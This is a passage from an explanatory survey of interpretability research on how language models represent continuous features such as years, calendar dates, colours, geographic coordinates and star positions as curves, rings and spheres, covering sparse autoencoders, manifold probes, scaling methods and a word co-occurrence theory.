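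Modell and colleagues assume that an activation is a sum of contributions from the features present in the text. Each contribution has a strength and a direction. The direction is a vector $\phi(z)$ of length 1 that depends on the feature's value $z$, such as 1945 for the year feature.

Their first assumption, the *continuous correspondence hypothesis*, is that $\phi$ is continuous and maps different values to different directions. They also assume throughout that the set of values is closed and bounded. Together, these imply that the directions form a shape with the same topology as the feature. A range of years becomes a curve that never crosses itself, and a yearly cycle becomes a closed loop. The hypothesis doesn't constrain distances, so half the curve of years could belong to a single decade.

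The second hypothesis is that cosine similarity reflects distance, at least for values close together:

$$\text{CosSim}(\phi(z), \phi(z')) = g\big(d(z, z')^2\big), \qquad g'(0) < 0$$

Here $g$ is a smooth function that decreases at zero, so directions become less similar as values move apart. We don't need to know $g$, but it has to be the same everywhere along the feature, so that a gap of one year has the same effect in 1910 as in 1990.

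Theorem 1 says that under both hypotheses, every path through the feature's values has a length proportional to that of the matching path through the representation:

$$L(\gamma) = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; L(\eta)$$

where $\eta$ is the path through the values and $\gamma$ the path through the representation. The reason is fairly simple. A direction has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself, so $g(0) = 1$, and for a small distance $d$ the similarity is about $1 + g'(0)d^2$. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, which here comes to about $-2g'(0)d^2$. A small step of size $d$ therefore has length $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$ in the representation. Every small step has the same factor, so the whole path does too.

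The theorem concerns lengths measured along the shape. Opposite points on a circle of radius 1, for example, are $\pi$ apart along the circle but 2 apart in a straight line.

The theorem's conclusion follows mostly from its second hypothesis, which already requires a constant local scale. Any smooth curve of years would also satisfy the conclusion for *some* distance between years, because we could define the distance as length along the curve. The theory is informative when a simple distance, chosen for independent reasons, fits.

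### What a bend makes readable

A straight line would be enough to keep the years in order, but Modell and colleagues suggest that a curve lets a later layer compute more functions of a value as weighted sums, as in the earlier example of powers of $z$.

Suppose a later layer needs a signal that is high for the 1940s and low for the decades on either side, perhaps to make the word "wartime" more likely. If the years lie along a straight line, every weighted sum of the activation's entries rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant from 1900 to 1999, so none can peak in the 1940s. Along a curve that bends through enough additional dimensions, one weighted sum can peak in the 1940s and another in the 1970s.

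The drawback of bending is that it uses more dimensions. To make every polynomial in $z$ up to degree $p$ readable with vectors of length 1, Modell and colleagues use $p + 2$ dimensions, one of which keeps the length constant. Those dimensions overlap slightly with the ones that other features use, since models appear to represent far more features than they have dimensions. Modell and colleagues call their argument a working hypothesis. It shows how a bend would be useful, but not that training produces bends for this reason.

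### Years on a logarithmic scale

For their first test, Modell and colleagues took the year activations that Engels and colleagues had isolated in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They rescaled each vector to length 1 and linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours. The length of the shortest route through these links between two points approximates the distance between them along the curve.

They ranked the points by their distance from the average position of 1900. The ranking almost perfectly matched the true order of the years (Kendall's $\tau$ = 0.97). This match also shows that the curve is open, although it looks circular in a two-dimensional plot. If 1999 had been next to 1900, the distance from 1900 would have risen until about mid-century and then fallen.

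The distances did not fit an evenly spaced timeline, because recent years were further apart on the curve than early ones. Modell and colleagues then tried a logarithmic scale measured back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release:

$$d(x, y) = \big|\log(2019 - x) - \log(2019 - y)\big|$$

On this scale, equal ratios of "years ago" have equal lengths. From 1939 to 1979 is as far as from 1979 to 1999, because each step halves the time to 2019. For ten years at either end of the century, natural logarithms give

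$$\ln 119 - \ln 109 \approx 0.088 \quad \text{(1900 to 1910)}$$

$$\ln 30 - \ln 20 \approx 0.405 \quad \text{(1989 to 1999)}$$

The later interval is about 4.6 times as long as the earlier one. It covers 23% of the distance from 1900 to 1999 and the earlier one covers 5%, whereas even spacing would give each 10%. Half of the curve's length would fall after 1970.

Distances along GPT-2's curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances on this scale. Modell and colleagues also checked the second hypothesis directly. They found a value of 0.84 for a coefficient that would be 1 if the distance between two years completely determined their cosine similarity.

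The fit is striking for such a simple formula, but the researchers chose the formula after even spacing had failed. Both scales keep the years in the same order, and any open curve would fit some rescaling of the calendar. Another function that stretches recent decades might do nearly as well. The result also comes from one layer of one small model. A stronger test would be to check whether the best reference year moves with the release year in a model released at another time.

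### Calendar dates and hues

Modell and colleagues tested dates and colours on one of OpenAI's embedding models, which outputs vectors with 3,072 entries. Their results therefore concern these output vectors, not activations inside a model that writes text.

The inputs were dates such as "1st January", one for each day of the year. Their vectors formed a loop, and distances along it correlated with distances around the calendar at 0.97. Cosine similarity tracked calendar distance for nearby dates but not for distant ones. The theory permits this because the second hypothesis applies only to short distances.

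The colour names and their colour codes came from a large online survey run by the webcomic xkcd. Modell and colleagues removed pale and very bright colours, names that also refer to things such as fruits or gemstones, and some remaining outliers. The names they kept formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel: red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red.

The distances between hues in the model matched the colour wheel only weakly. This may be due to the wheel as much as to the model. Modell and colleagues measured distance on the wheel by hue angle, and equal steps in hue angle don't look equally large to people, which is one of the problems CIELAB addresses. The model's distances could still match perceived differences more closely.

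The whole method has the same difficulty, because the researcher has to propose the distance. That is easy for dates, but it is hard to say how far apart two emotions should be. Modell and colleagues mention learning the distance from the data as an alternative, though the learned distance would still have to make sense to people.

The embedding vectors showed a plausible isometry only after projection onto their first few principal components, but Modell and colleagues found clear structure in the remaining components too. A projection that makes the calendar look regular could remove meaningful differences between dates. For example, "3rd July" and "4th July" are adjacent, but it is useful for a model of American English to separate them because the 4th is Independence Day.

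Distances along the curve also depend on which points are linked as neighbours. If two distant parts of a bent curve pass close to each other, noise can link them, and the shortest route will then take that link instead of following the curve. One false link can make many distances far too small. Modell and colleagues say that researchers often have to remove such links by hand, which isn't practical for thousands of features.

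### The colour bowl and other shapes in Llama

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined more properties in a larger model. The researchers wrote prompts that varied in a single value and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The activations for about 900 hex codes, in sentences that ended "is for the color", formed a *paraboloid*, a bowl-shaped surface. Hue ran in a circle around the bowl, and lightness was the other dimension. Singh and Chopra had found their colour wheel in a two-dimensional map, which has less room for lightness.

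Weekdays again formed a ring, while people's ages and temperatures in Fahrenheit formed lines. A set of 199 years formed a helix, which looks like a circle from one end but keeps its points in order along its length. A helix could also explain why GPT-2's years looked circular in one plot but turned out to lie on an open curve, though the two models may not represent years the same way.

Geographical coordinates gave a hierarchical tree instead of a map. The prompts ended with "are in the country of", so the model was predicting a country name at the last token. That may have favoured groups over coordinates, and the shape may differ when the model is predicting something else.

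Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether these positions affect the output. For temperature, they divided the range into bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and moved in small steps from each average, or *centroid*, to the next. At each step, they changed the activation of a fixed prompt accordingly and recorded the probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot". These probabilities changed smoothly along the path, as did those of the day names along a path from Wednesday to Thursday.

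So the output depends on where the activation lies within the shape. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether the curvature matters, because the route between neighbouring centroids is straight. Comparing this route with a straight line from the first centroid to the last would be more informative, since most of that line would lie off the curve.

### Why a dictionary can hide a shape

Bhalla and colleagues mainly study how SAEs represent these shapes. In the ideal case, which they call *capture*, the SAE uses the same small group of directions for every point on the shape, and these directions span the space that contains it. The alternative is *tiling*, in which different directions cover different parts of the shape.

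They trained five types of SAE on Llama's activations and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None captured the shapes compactly. For each shape, they added directions one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed it. The reconstruction kept improving well after the group had more directions than the shape has dimensions. They call this *dilution*, because the shape is spread across many overlapping directions and no small group is enough to reconstruct it. In the shape for years, some directions became active every ten years, following the last digit, and others followed the decade.

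Someone who inspected only one of these directions might label it "years ending in 7" and miss the curve. Different SAEs learned different directions, but Bhalla and colleagues found that they assigned closely matching positions to the points of one shape. This makes it less likely that the SAEs created the shapes.

The study also challenges the search method of Engels and colleagues, who grouped directions by cosine similarity. If an SAE captures a shape, the few directions that span it can be nearly perpendicular. If it tiles the shape, directions for distant parts can point in quite different ways. Bhalla and colleagues propose grouping directions by when they are active, using the *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets. For each direction $i$, let $s_i$ be 1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability

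$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often direction $i$ is active overall. After allowing for all the other directions, $J_{ij}$ is positive if directions $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Both signs can reveal a shape, since directions that jointly span a ring are active together, while directions for Monday and Thursday rarely are.

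Of five measures compared on colours, weekdays and temperature, the Ising model and a simpler count of joint activity separated the three groups most clearly, while cosine similarity failed to separate them. That failure could help explain why Engels and colleagues found so few shapes, but the comparison used only three directions per property, and cosine similarity had succeeded with weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral. Applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising method recovered colours, temperature and political bias. It also found a shape that Bhalla and colleagues had not looked for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

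### A probe that chooses its own target

Researchers with labelled examples can avoid SAEs altogether. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduces the *Manifold Probe*, which extends the linear probe to curves and surfaces. "Superposition" here means that an activation adds up the representations of many concepts:

$$x = \phi(z) + \eta$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the part that depends on the value of interest, such as the release year of a song, and $\eta$ is everything else.

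An ordinary probe predicts the year itself. The Manifold Probe looks for the function of the year that a weighted sum can predict best, by minimising

$$\sum_i \big(f(z_i) - w^\top x_i - b\big)^2$$

plus penalties on large weights and on functions that wiggle too much. It chooses the function $f$ and the weights $w$ together. To rule out the trivial solution in which $f$ is zero everywhere, $f$ must have mean 0 and variance 1. The probe then finds a second function that is uncorrelated with the first, a third that is uncorrelated with both, and so on.

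In its second stage, the probe works in the opposite direction. For each function $f_k$, it uses regression to find the vector $u_k$ by which the activations move as $f_k$ increases. The estimated curve is

$$\hat\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z)$$

The probe thus estimates both of the "directions" distinguished earlier, the weights $w$ and the vectors $u$.

Modell applied the method to Llama-2-7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset. The most readable function was almost exactly the year itself, so the ordinary probe already had the best single target. Several other functions were also readable. After a rotation to make them easier to interpret, five of them roughly separated the decades, with an $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.44 on works outside the training data. These scores are modest, but a straight timeline could not provide functions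 that peak in one decade, as a curved one should.

For 17,381 places in the United States, the best function was more readable than either latitude or longitude. After a similar rotation, many functions picked out single states. State labels would produce such functions directly, but so would a map that bends through enough dimensions, so this result doesn't show whether the model stores coordinates or labels.

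The method assumes that the value of interest is independent of everything else the activation encodes. Release years don't meet this condition well, since disco belongs mostly to the 1970s and hip-hop came later. The estimated curve follows the average activation for each year, so it may reflect musical style as well as the date.

Modell also used the curve to change the model's answers. He took 1,400 works, 200 from each decade, and added a multiple of $\hat\phi(z)$ to the activation at the last token of each title. He then measured the probability that the model would give a release year within two years of the target $z$. He did this for 70 target years at each of the 32 layers. The intervention had some success, mostly at layers 8 and 14, depending on the decade of the work. The effect fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20, although a probe could still recover the release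 year there. The model may already have copied the date to later tokens by that depth.

The model still gave a valid year in nearly all cases, except when the target was in the 1950s. The added vector may also encode information about musical style, so the result shows that something along the curve affects the answer, but not that the date alone does.

The Manifold Probe needs many more examples than an activation has entries, which could mean tens of thousands for the largest models. If fewer are available, Modell suggests first reducing the activations with PCA, but the shape would then again depend on which components the researcher kept.

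## Whether places on Earth and in the sky lie on a plane or a sphere

Suva, the capital of Fiji, and Apia, the capital of Samoa, are only about 1,160 km apart, but they lie on opposite sides of the 180° meridian. Suva is at about 178° east and Apia at about 172° west. If we write western longitudes as negative numbers, these become 178 and −172, which differ by 350, although the cities are only about 10 degrees of longitude apart. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes had to predict these numbers, so a model that represented Fiji and Samoa as neighbours would have scored badly on at least one of them.

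The jump disappears if we treat each place as a point on a sphere of radius 1. For latitude $\varphi$ and longitude $\lambda$, the point is

$$(x, y, z) = (\cos\varphi\cos\lambda,\ \cos\varphi\sin\lambda,\ \sin\varphi)$$

Suva becomes (−0.95, 0.03, −0.31) and Apia (−0.96, −0.14, −0.24), which are close in all three coordinates. A linear probe can predict three numbers as easily as two, since the weight matrix $W$ only needs a third column. The researcher then rescales the prediction to length 1 and converts it back to latitude and longitude. The conversion is nonlinear, but it has no weights to fit, so it can't add geographic information.

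A linear probe's score can depend a good deal on which coordinates it predicts. Suppose a model stored every place as its exact point on the globe, and the places were spread evenly over the Earth. A probe for $x$, $y$ and $z$ would be perfect. The best probe for latitude would reach an $R^2$ of 0.99, but the best one for longitude would reach only 0.56, because longitude jumps from 180° to −180°, just as the date jumps at the end of the year on a yearly circle. Llama-2-7B scored about equally well on latitude and longitude in Barenholtz's tests, but this does not rule out a globe. Few of the places in that data lie near the jump, so a globe would lower the longitude score much less than in this calculation.

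Some researchers choose flat coordinates for convenience. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes experiments on 5,075 cities that began with spherical coordinates and switched to a flat map because linear probes can read it cleanly. The paper argues that a nonlinear model has no fundamental reason to prefer either geometry.

### Fitting one shape after another

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Happens*, developed a way to compare shapes on the same activations. They call it *supervised multidimensional scaling* (SMDS). The researcher proposes a shape and computes the ideal distance $d(y_i, y_j)$ between every two labels. For a ring of dates numbered from 0 to 1, this is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle:

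$$d(y_i, y_j) = 2\sin\big(\pi\min(|y_i - y_j|,\ 1 - |y_i - y_j|)\big)$$

SMDS then looks for a linear projection $W$ of the activations $x$ that reproduces these distances, by minimising

$$\sum_{i<j}\big(\|W(x_i - x_j)\|^2 - d(y_i, y_j)^2\big)^2$$

Finally, the researcher applies the projection to held-out examples and measures the remaining error, called *stress*:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\|W(x_i - x_j)\| - d(y_i, y_j)\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d(y_i, y_j)^2}$$

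The procedure can be repeated with any distance. A straight line puts 31 December as far as possible from 1 January, while a ring puts them side by side, so $W$ has to match different distances for each shape. Tiblias and colleagues report $-\log S$, which is higher for a better fit.

They mainly studied time. Each prompt described three people, gave a date, duration or other expression of time for each, and ended with a question such as who took the bus first. The table shows which of seven candidate shapes fitted best in Llama-3.2-3B, next to the score for a straight line.

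| Temporal concept | Best shape | Best score | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar dates | ring | 2.268 | 1.854 |
| Dates, when the question is about seasons | separate clusters | 6.846 | 6.310 |
| Times of day | ring | 1.210 | 0.720 |
| Times, when the question is about parts of the day | separate clusters | 6.979 | 6.450 |
| Durations | logarithmic line | 2.943 | 1.866 |
| Frequencies, such as "every 3 days" | logarithmic line | 3.573 | 1.805 |
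| Events of the twentieth century | half circle | 1.985 | 1.808 |

The ring of dates matches the loops that other methods found. The clusters for seasons came from prompts with the same kind of context but a different ending, so the shape at the end of a prompt depends on what the model has to answer. The logarithmic lines are less certain, because the durations in the prompts, which ran from one day to four years, were roughly logarithmically spaced. Tiblias and colleagues say that this spacing may have produced the compression.

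Many of the scores are close, and in ten-fold cross-validation the best shape for most concepts was not clearly better than those ranked second to fourth. Tiblias and colleagues then resampled the data 500 times, which made nearly all the winners statistically significant. More resampling reduces the uncertainty about an average, but it adds no new prompts. They also consider that a model may have several valid shapes for one concept and no single best one.

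### The fit for cities

For geography, Tiblias and colleagues wrote 2,000 prompts in which three people live in three cities, such as Boston, Toronto and Cancún, followed by "The person who lives closest to Luke is". They took the activation at the last token of Luke's city and compared four sets of ideal distances:

- *Plane:* latitude and longitude are flat coordinates.
- *Cylinder:* longitude wraps around, and latitude is height.
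- *Sphere:* distances run in a straight line through the Earth.
- *Great circle:* distances run along the Earth's surface.

| Model | Plane | Cylinder | Great circle | Sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.931 | 2.071 | 2.118 | 2.285 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.768 | 1.906 | 1.975 | 2.135 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.947 | 2.070 | 2.073 | 2.248 |

The sphere fits best in all three models. If the logarithms are natural, Llama's stress is 0.145 for the plane and 0.102 for the sphere. The square roots of these values give a typical error of 38% of the typical distance on the plane and 32% on the sphere, so neither fit is close. Tiblias and colleagues give no error bars or significance tests for the cities, but the shapes rank in the same order in every model.

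The comparison may also favour the sphere, because even a projection with no geographic information would have lower stress on a sphere than on a plane. Distances between points on a sphere vary less, relative to their average, than distances on a flat map. If a projection had exactly the right shape but shuffled the places, its stress would be about 0.22 on a sphere and 0.50 on a plane, for places spread evenly over the globe. In the table's units, the sphere would lead by about 0.8, which is more than its actual lead of 0.30 to 0.37.

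This calculation doesn't rule out the sphere, because real cities are unevenly distributed and the sphere's built-in advantage shrinks as both fits improve. But the controls for time suggest that the problem is real. When Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels, Llama-3.2-3B still scored 0.995 for the ring of dates, compared with 0.513 for the logarithmic line of durations. They present the shuffled scores as evidence that SMDS does not invent structure. That is fair for most concepts, but for times of day the real labels scored only 0.22 higher than the shuffled ones. Testing each of the four geographical shapes with shuffled labels would show how much of the sphere's lead comes from the models.

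The country-label problem applies here too, since $W$ could map unrelated country directions to the correct positions on a globe as easily as on a flat map. Tiblias and colleagues did not report a test that left out whole countries.

SMDS can rank only the shapes a researcher thinks of, as Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge. For example, their four candidates did not include a tree of regions, the shape that Llama-3.1-8B's activations took when the model was about to name a country. Modell's Manifold Probe does not require a list of candidates, because it fits flexible functions of latitude and longitude. But he applied it only to places in the United States, which covers so little of the globe that a plane and a sphere are hard to tell apart.

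### Does longitude close into a loop?

On a globe, longitude forms a closed loop, which researchers can test for without fitting a whole sphere. The three arcs of cities from Feuerstein and colleagues provide such a test, and the arcs rank in the same order by Pearson's $r$ as by Kendall's $\tau$.

| Arc | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pearson's $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan to Budapest | 0.788 | 0.790 |
| Budapest to Tokyo | 0.451 | 0.700 |
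| Tokyo east to Manhattan | 0.848 | 0.931 |

The route from Tokyo to Manhattan has the best correlations, even though it crosses the date line. The crossing matters because a line and a circle would order cities along the route differently. Consider five cities along the arc, from west to east: Tokyo (140°), Auckland (175°), Honolulu (−158°), Los Angeles (−118°) and New York (−74°). If a model arranged longitudes along a straight line in numerical order, Auckland would lie beyond Tokyo at one end, and Los Angeles and Honolulu would lie beyond New York at the other. Scores along an axis from Tokyo to New York would then put only six of the ten pairs of cities in the right order, for a $\tau$ of 0.2. If the model arranged longitudes on a circle, scores along the same axis would put all ten pairs in the right order.

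The result is therefore good evidence that longitudes do not lie on a straight line, but weaker evidence that they form a regular loop, because regional associations could again produce the same order. Feuerstein and colleagues plan to replace the straight axis with a circular projection. They suspect that the Budapest–Tokyo arc did worse because its cities are close together.

In the temporal half of their study, differences between the political parties were apparently mixed into the axis for time. For OpenAI's ada-002, $\tau$ was 0.59 across all the State of the Union addresses, but 0.80 for those by Democratic presidents alone and 0.72 for those by Republicans alone. Their news axis failed for days outside the period of its examples, which would also be consistent with a curved path through time, since a straight axis matches a curve only over a short stretch.

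### A map of the night sky

Stars and constellations are a better test of whether a model encodes positions on a sphere than cities are, because they cover the whole sky. Most of the Pacific has no cities, and that is where a globe and a standard flat map differ most. Stars and constellations also don't belong to countries, so they lack some of the associations, such as language and currency, that complicate the maps of cities. Their names can still indicate the hemisphere, however, because astronomers named many far southern constellations, such as Telescopium, after instruments.

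In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) tested seven open models, with 32 to 235 billion parameters, on the names of 188 objects in the sky: 85 bright stars, all 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They put each name into 25 prompts about what is nearby, such as "in the night sky X is not far from" and "the closest constellation to X is", giving 4,700 inputs. None of the prompts mentioned coordinates.

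Berdnikov and Liokumovich recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt at every layer and reduced its dimensionality with PCA. They fitted a linear regression from the leading components, usually eight, to each object's three coordinates on a unit sphere. For *leave-one-out* validation, they removed one object, fitted the regression on the other 187, predicted the removed object's position, and repeated this for every object.

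In six of the seven models, $R^2$ at the best layers was between 0.65 and 0.85, and the median angular error was between 12° and 21°. Random guessing would give a median error of 90°, because half of a sphere lies within 90° of any point on it. Most constellations have a radius of 10° to 15°, so the regression's predictions are usually in the right part of the sky but can easily fall in a neighbouring constellation.

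Leaving out one object is a fairly mild test. When Betelgeuse is left out, Rigel and the constellation Orion are still in the training data, and the regression can place Betelgeuse by its similarity to them. But the regression has only eight weights and a constant for each coordinate. If the 88 constellations had unrelated directions, so few weights could not map them all to their correct positions. Most of the arrangement must already be in the activations, which we could not conclude from a probe with thousands of weights.

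In the early layers, the sphere was weak and spread over many components. It grew stronger with depth, and in many models it eventually occupied the second to fourth components, while the first component separated stars from constellations.

### Ruling out a flat star chart

Astronomers record positions as *right ascension* and *declination*, the sky's equivalents of longitude and latitude, and a model could have learned a flat chart of these numbers. A chart and a sphere have much in common, so a good fit for the sphere doesn't exclude the chart. Berdnikov and Liokumovich therefore made the two compete to explain the same distances. Squared distances add up over perpendicular coordinates, so they regressed the squared distances between activations on the squared differences in each coordinate:

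$$M = \beta_x M_x + \beta_y M_y + \beta_z M_z + \beta_{\text{RA}} M_{\text{RA}} + \beta_{\text{Dec}} M_{\text{Dec}} + \eta$$

Here $M$ contains the squared distances between the objects' activations, $M_x$ contains the squared differences in $x$, and so on, and $\eta$ is the error. The coordinate $x$ is the sine of the declination, which is so close to the declination that the regression can't separate the two. Only right ascension, which jumps from 360° to 0°, distinguishes the chart from the sphere. Its weight was zero or negative, while the sphere's other two coordinates had substantial weights. This is more convincing than comparing separate fits for each shape, although it covers only the eight leading components.

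They also looked for a three-dimensional map of space, in which distant stars would lie further from the centre than near ones. The correlations with real distance were weak and differed in sign between models. Constellations did lie further out than stars, so the sphere is not perfectly round. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) reanalysed the same activations and found a more complex pattern of *spherical harmonics*, which are waves over a sphere, in five of the seven models.

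### The effect of model size and of the prompts

The study shows no simple effect of model size. The smallest model, with 32 billion parameters, was among the six successes, while the one failure, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion. Like several of the others, gpt-oss uses only some of its parameters for each token, and it uses the fewest in the set, about 5 billion, which may be relevant. Berdnikov and Liokumovich considered whether the raw prompts caused the failure, since gpt-oss was trained on a special conversation format, but the sphere was even harder to decode in that format. They tested no model below 32 billion parameters, so the size at which the sphere first appears is unknown.

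Prompt wording matters much more here than it did for the Llama-2 maps. With 25 general prompts, such as "the age of X is estimated to be" and "X is known for", the eight leading components contained almost no information about position. With 32 components, the signal was weak and faded in the later layers. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had started with more varied prompts and kept the types that worked best, which were about immediate neighbours and clearly referred to the night sky.

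These prompts may help create the sphere. After "the closest constellation to Betelgeuse is", the model predicts a set of likely names, and it predicts a similar set for Rigel. If the activations reflect these predictions, objects close together in the sky will have similar activations, and their overlapping neighbourhoods could form a sphere. This would require information about which objects are neighbours, but not their coordinates.

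When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked directly for right ascension and declination, however, the models that can reason before answering located most of the stars and other non-constellation objects to within 1°. Even gpt-oss did so for more than 70% of them. The sphere has errors of 12° or more, which makes it far too coarse to be the source of those answers, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what the models use it for.

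## How word co-occurrence can produce circles, curves and spheres

Berdnikov and Liokumovich left open whether their sphere of stars comes from how often the names of sky objects appear together in text. A few months earlier, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) had given this kind of explanation for calendar months, years and places. Its theory derives the shape of word vectors from a table of word counts.

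### From word counts to vectors

Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$ in a body of text, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ appear within a few words of each other. If the two words were unrelated, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The theory uses the difference between the two, divided by their average:

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

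The expression on the right is pointwise mutual information, which Abdou and colleagues used as the baseline in their colour study. For a pair that appears together twice as often as it would by chance, $M^\star$ is 0.67 and the logarithm is 0.69. The two values differ more at the extremes. For a pair that never appears together, $M^\star$ is −2 and the logarithm is minus infinity.

The popular algorithm word2vec never builds this table. It reads through the text and adjusts its vectors a little at a time. However, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found a simpler training objective that gives very similar results and can be solved exactly. The solution depends on the text only through its co-occurrence statistics. In its simplest form, training looks for the matrix $W$, with one row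 per word, that minimises

$$\|WW^\top - M^\star\|^2$$

Each entry of $WW^\top$ is the dot product of two word vectors, so words that appear together more often than expected by chance get similar vectors.

The best $W$ comes from the *eigenvectors* of $M^\star$. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each word, that keeps its proportions when we multiply it by the matrix. The factor by which it grows or shrinks is its *eigenvalue* $\lambda$. An eigenvector $v$ of length 1 gives word $i$ the coordinate $\sqrt{\lambda}\,v_i$. For word vectors with $d$ entries, we use the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. To find the shape that a group of words forms, we therefore need the eigenvectors of their part of the table.

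### The month circle, step by step

Karkada and colleagues assume that $M^\star$ has *translation symmetry*, meaning that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them. January and February are then as strongly associated as June and July, or December and January. Some months can still be more common than others, because $M^\star$ corrects for how often each word appears.

Suppose that the entry for months $d$ apart is $C(d) = 3 - d$, for $d$ from 0 to 6. These values are invented, and real entries can't exceed 2, but dividing them all by a constant would only shrink the resulting shape. The function $C$ is called the *kernel*. From January to December, January's row is

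$$3,\ 2,\ 1,\ 0,\ -1,\ -2,\ -3,\ -2,\ -1,\ 0,\ 1,\ 2$$

February's row has the same numbers shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front. Each later month's row is shifted one more place in the same way.

The eigenvectors of a table like this are waves. Number the months from 0 to 11 and take the wave with the value $\cos(30°km)$ in month $m$, which completes $k$ cycles a year. Multiplying the table by this wave gives each month a weighted sum of the wave's values. The months $d$ before and $d$ after month $m$ have the same weight, $C(d)$, and their values add up to

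$$\cos(30°k(m+d)) + \cos(30°k(m-d)) = 2\cos(30°km)\cos(30°kd)$$

Every pair therefore contributes a multiple of $\cos(30°km)$, the wave's own value in month $m$. The total multiple is the same for every month, so it is the eigenvalue:

$$\lambda_k = C(0) + 2\sum_{d=1}^{5} C(d)\cos(30°kd) + C(6)\cos(180°k)$$

For the first three frequencies, this gives

$$\lambda_1 = 3 + 2(1.73 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 1.73) + 3 \approx 14.9$$

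$$\lambda_2 = 3 + 2(1 - 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 - 1) - 3 = 0$$

$$\lambda_3 = 3 + 2(0 - 1 + 0 - 1 + 0) + 3 = 2$$

Frequency 5 has an eigenvalue of about 1.1, and frequencies 4 and 6 have eigenvalues of 0. For frequencies 1 to 5, the sine wave is also an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, so these waves come in pairs.

The squares of the cosine wave's 12 values add up to 6, so we divide the wave by $\sqrt6$ to give it length 1. The two leading coordinates of month $m$ are then

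$$\sqrt{\lambda_1/6}\;\big(\cos(30°m),\ \sin(30°m)\big)$$

The first two principal components place the months in order on a circle of radius 1.58, 30° apart, and account for 83% of the variance. The pair of components with frequency 3 adds a smaller circle of radius 0.58. The months go around this circle three times a year, so January, May and September share a point. In the full space, the months therefore lie on a large circle with a small ripple, but a plot of the first two principal components shows only the large circle.

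### Why years bend

Years form an open interval, because 1999 is not next to 1900. We can see why they bend without computing any eigenvectors. If the dot products match the table exactly, the squared distance between two word vectors is

$$\|w_i - w_j\|^2 = 2\,\big(C(0) - C(d)\big)$$

With the kernel $3 - d$, the squared distance between the points for two years that are $d$ steps apart is $2d$. Neighbouring years are $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, apart. Years two steps apart are at a distance of 2, which is less than the 2.83 they would be on a straight line, so the path bends at the year in between. On a straight, evenly spaced line, squared distance grows with $d^2$, and associations that weaken quickly at first and then level off can't produce that growth.

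Karkada and colleagues solve the problem for $C(d) = e^{-d/\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ sets how slowly the association fades. The eigenvectors are again waves, but they don't complete whole cycles. The leading eigenvector rises through most of the period and may turn back slightly near the ends. The next has its peak or trough in the middle. Plotted against each other, these two form an arch, which can look like a circle with a gap. Faster waves have smaller amplitudes and appear as ripples in further dimensions.

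In the theory of Modell and colleagues, similarity also depends on distance, but over small distances it must fall with the square of the distance. The exponential kernel instead falls in proportion to the distance. On a closed loop like the calendar, the slow waves by themselves meet the theory's condition. But each faster wave adds length to the curve, so distances measured along it depend partly on how many components the researcher keeps.

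### How a linear probe reads a curved timeline

A linear probe has to combine waves into a straight ramp to recover the year. For dates on a yearly circle, the first pair of waves alone gives the $R^2$ of 0.61 from the earlier example. Adding the second frequency raises it to 0.76, and the third to 0.83. Years are easier to recover because their leading wave already resembles a ramp. If $\sigma$ is half the length of the period, that wave alone has an $R^2$ of about 0.95.

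Karkada and colleagues prove a limit on the squared error of the best probe that uses only the first $r$ principal components. If items are evenly spaced on a continuum that wraps around, and slower waves have larger eigenvalues, the limit is proportional to $1/r$ for a timeline and $1/\sqrt r$ for a map. Halving the limit takes about twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map. This helps explain why Gurnee and Tegmark found much of the information about places and dates in about a dozen components.

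For places on a map, the leading waves vary slowly across the region, perhaps one from west to east and another from south to north. A probe can estimate longitude and latitude from these waves even if the representations of the places lie on a curved sheet.

### Tests on Wikipedia vectors and Gemma

Karkada and colleagues built the table from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, using the 25,000 most common words. The entries for pairs of months closely followed an exponential kernel that wraps around the year. The entries for pairs of years followed an ordinary exponential after the researchers shifted them by a constant.

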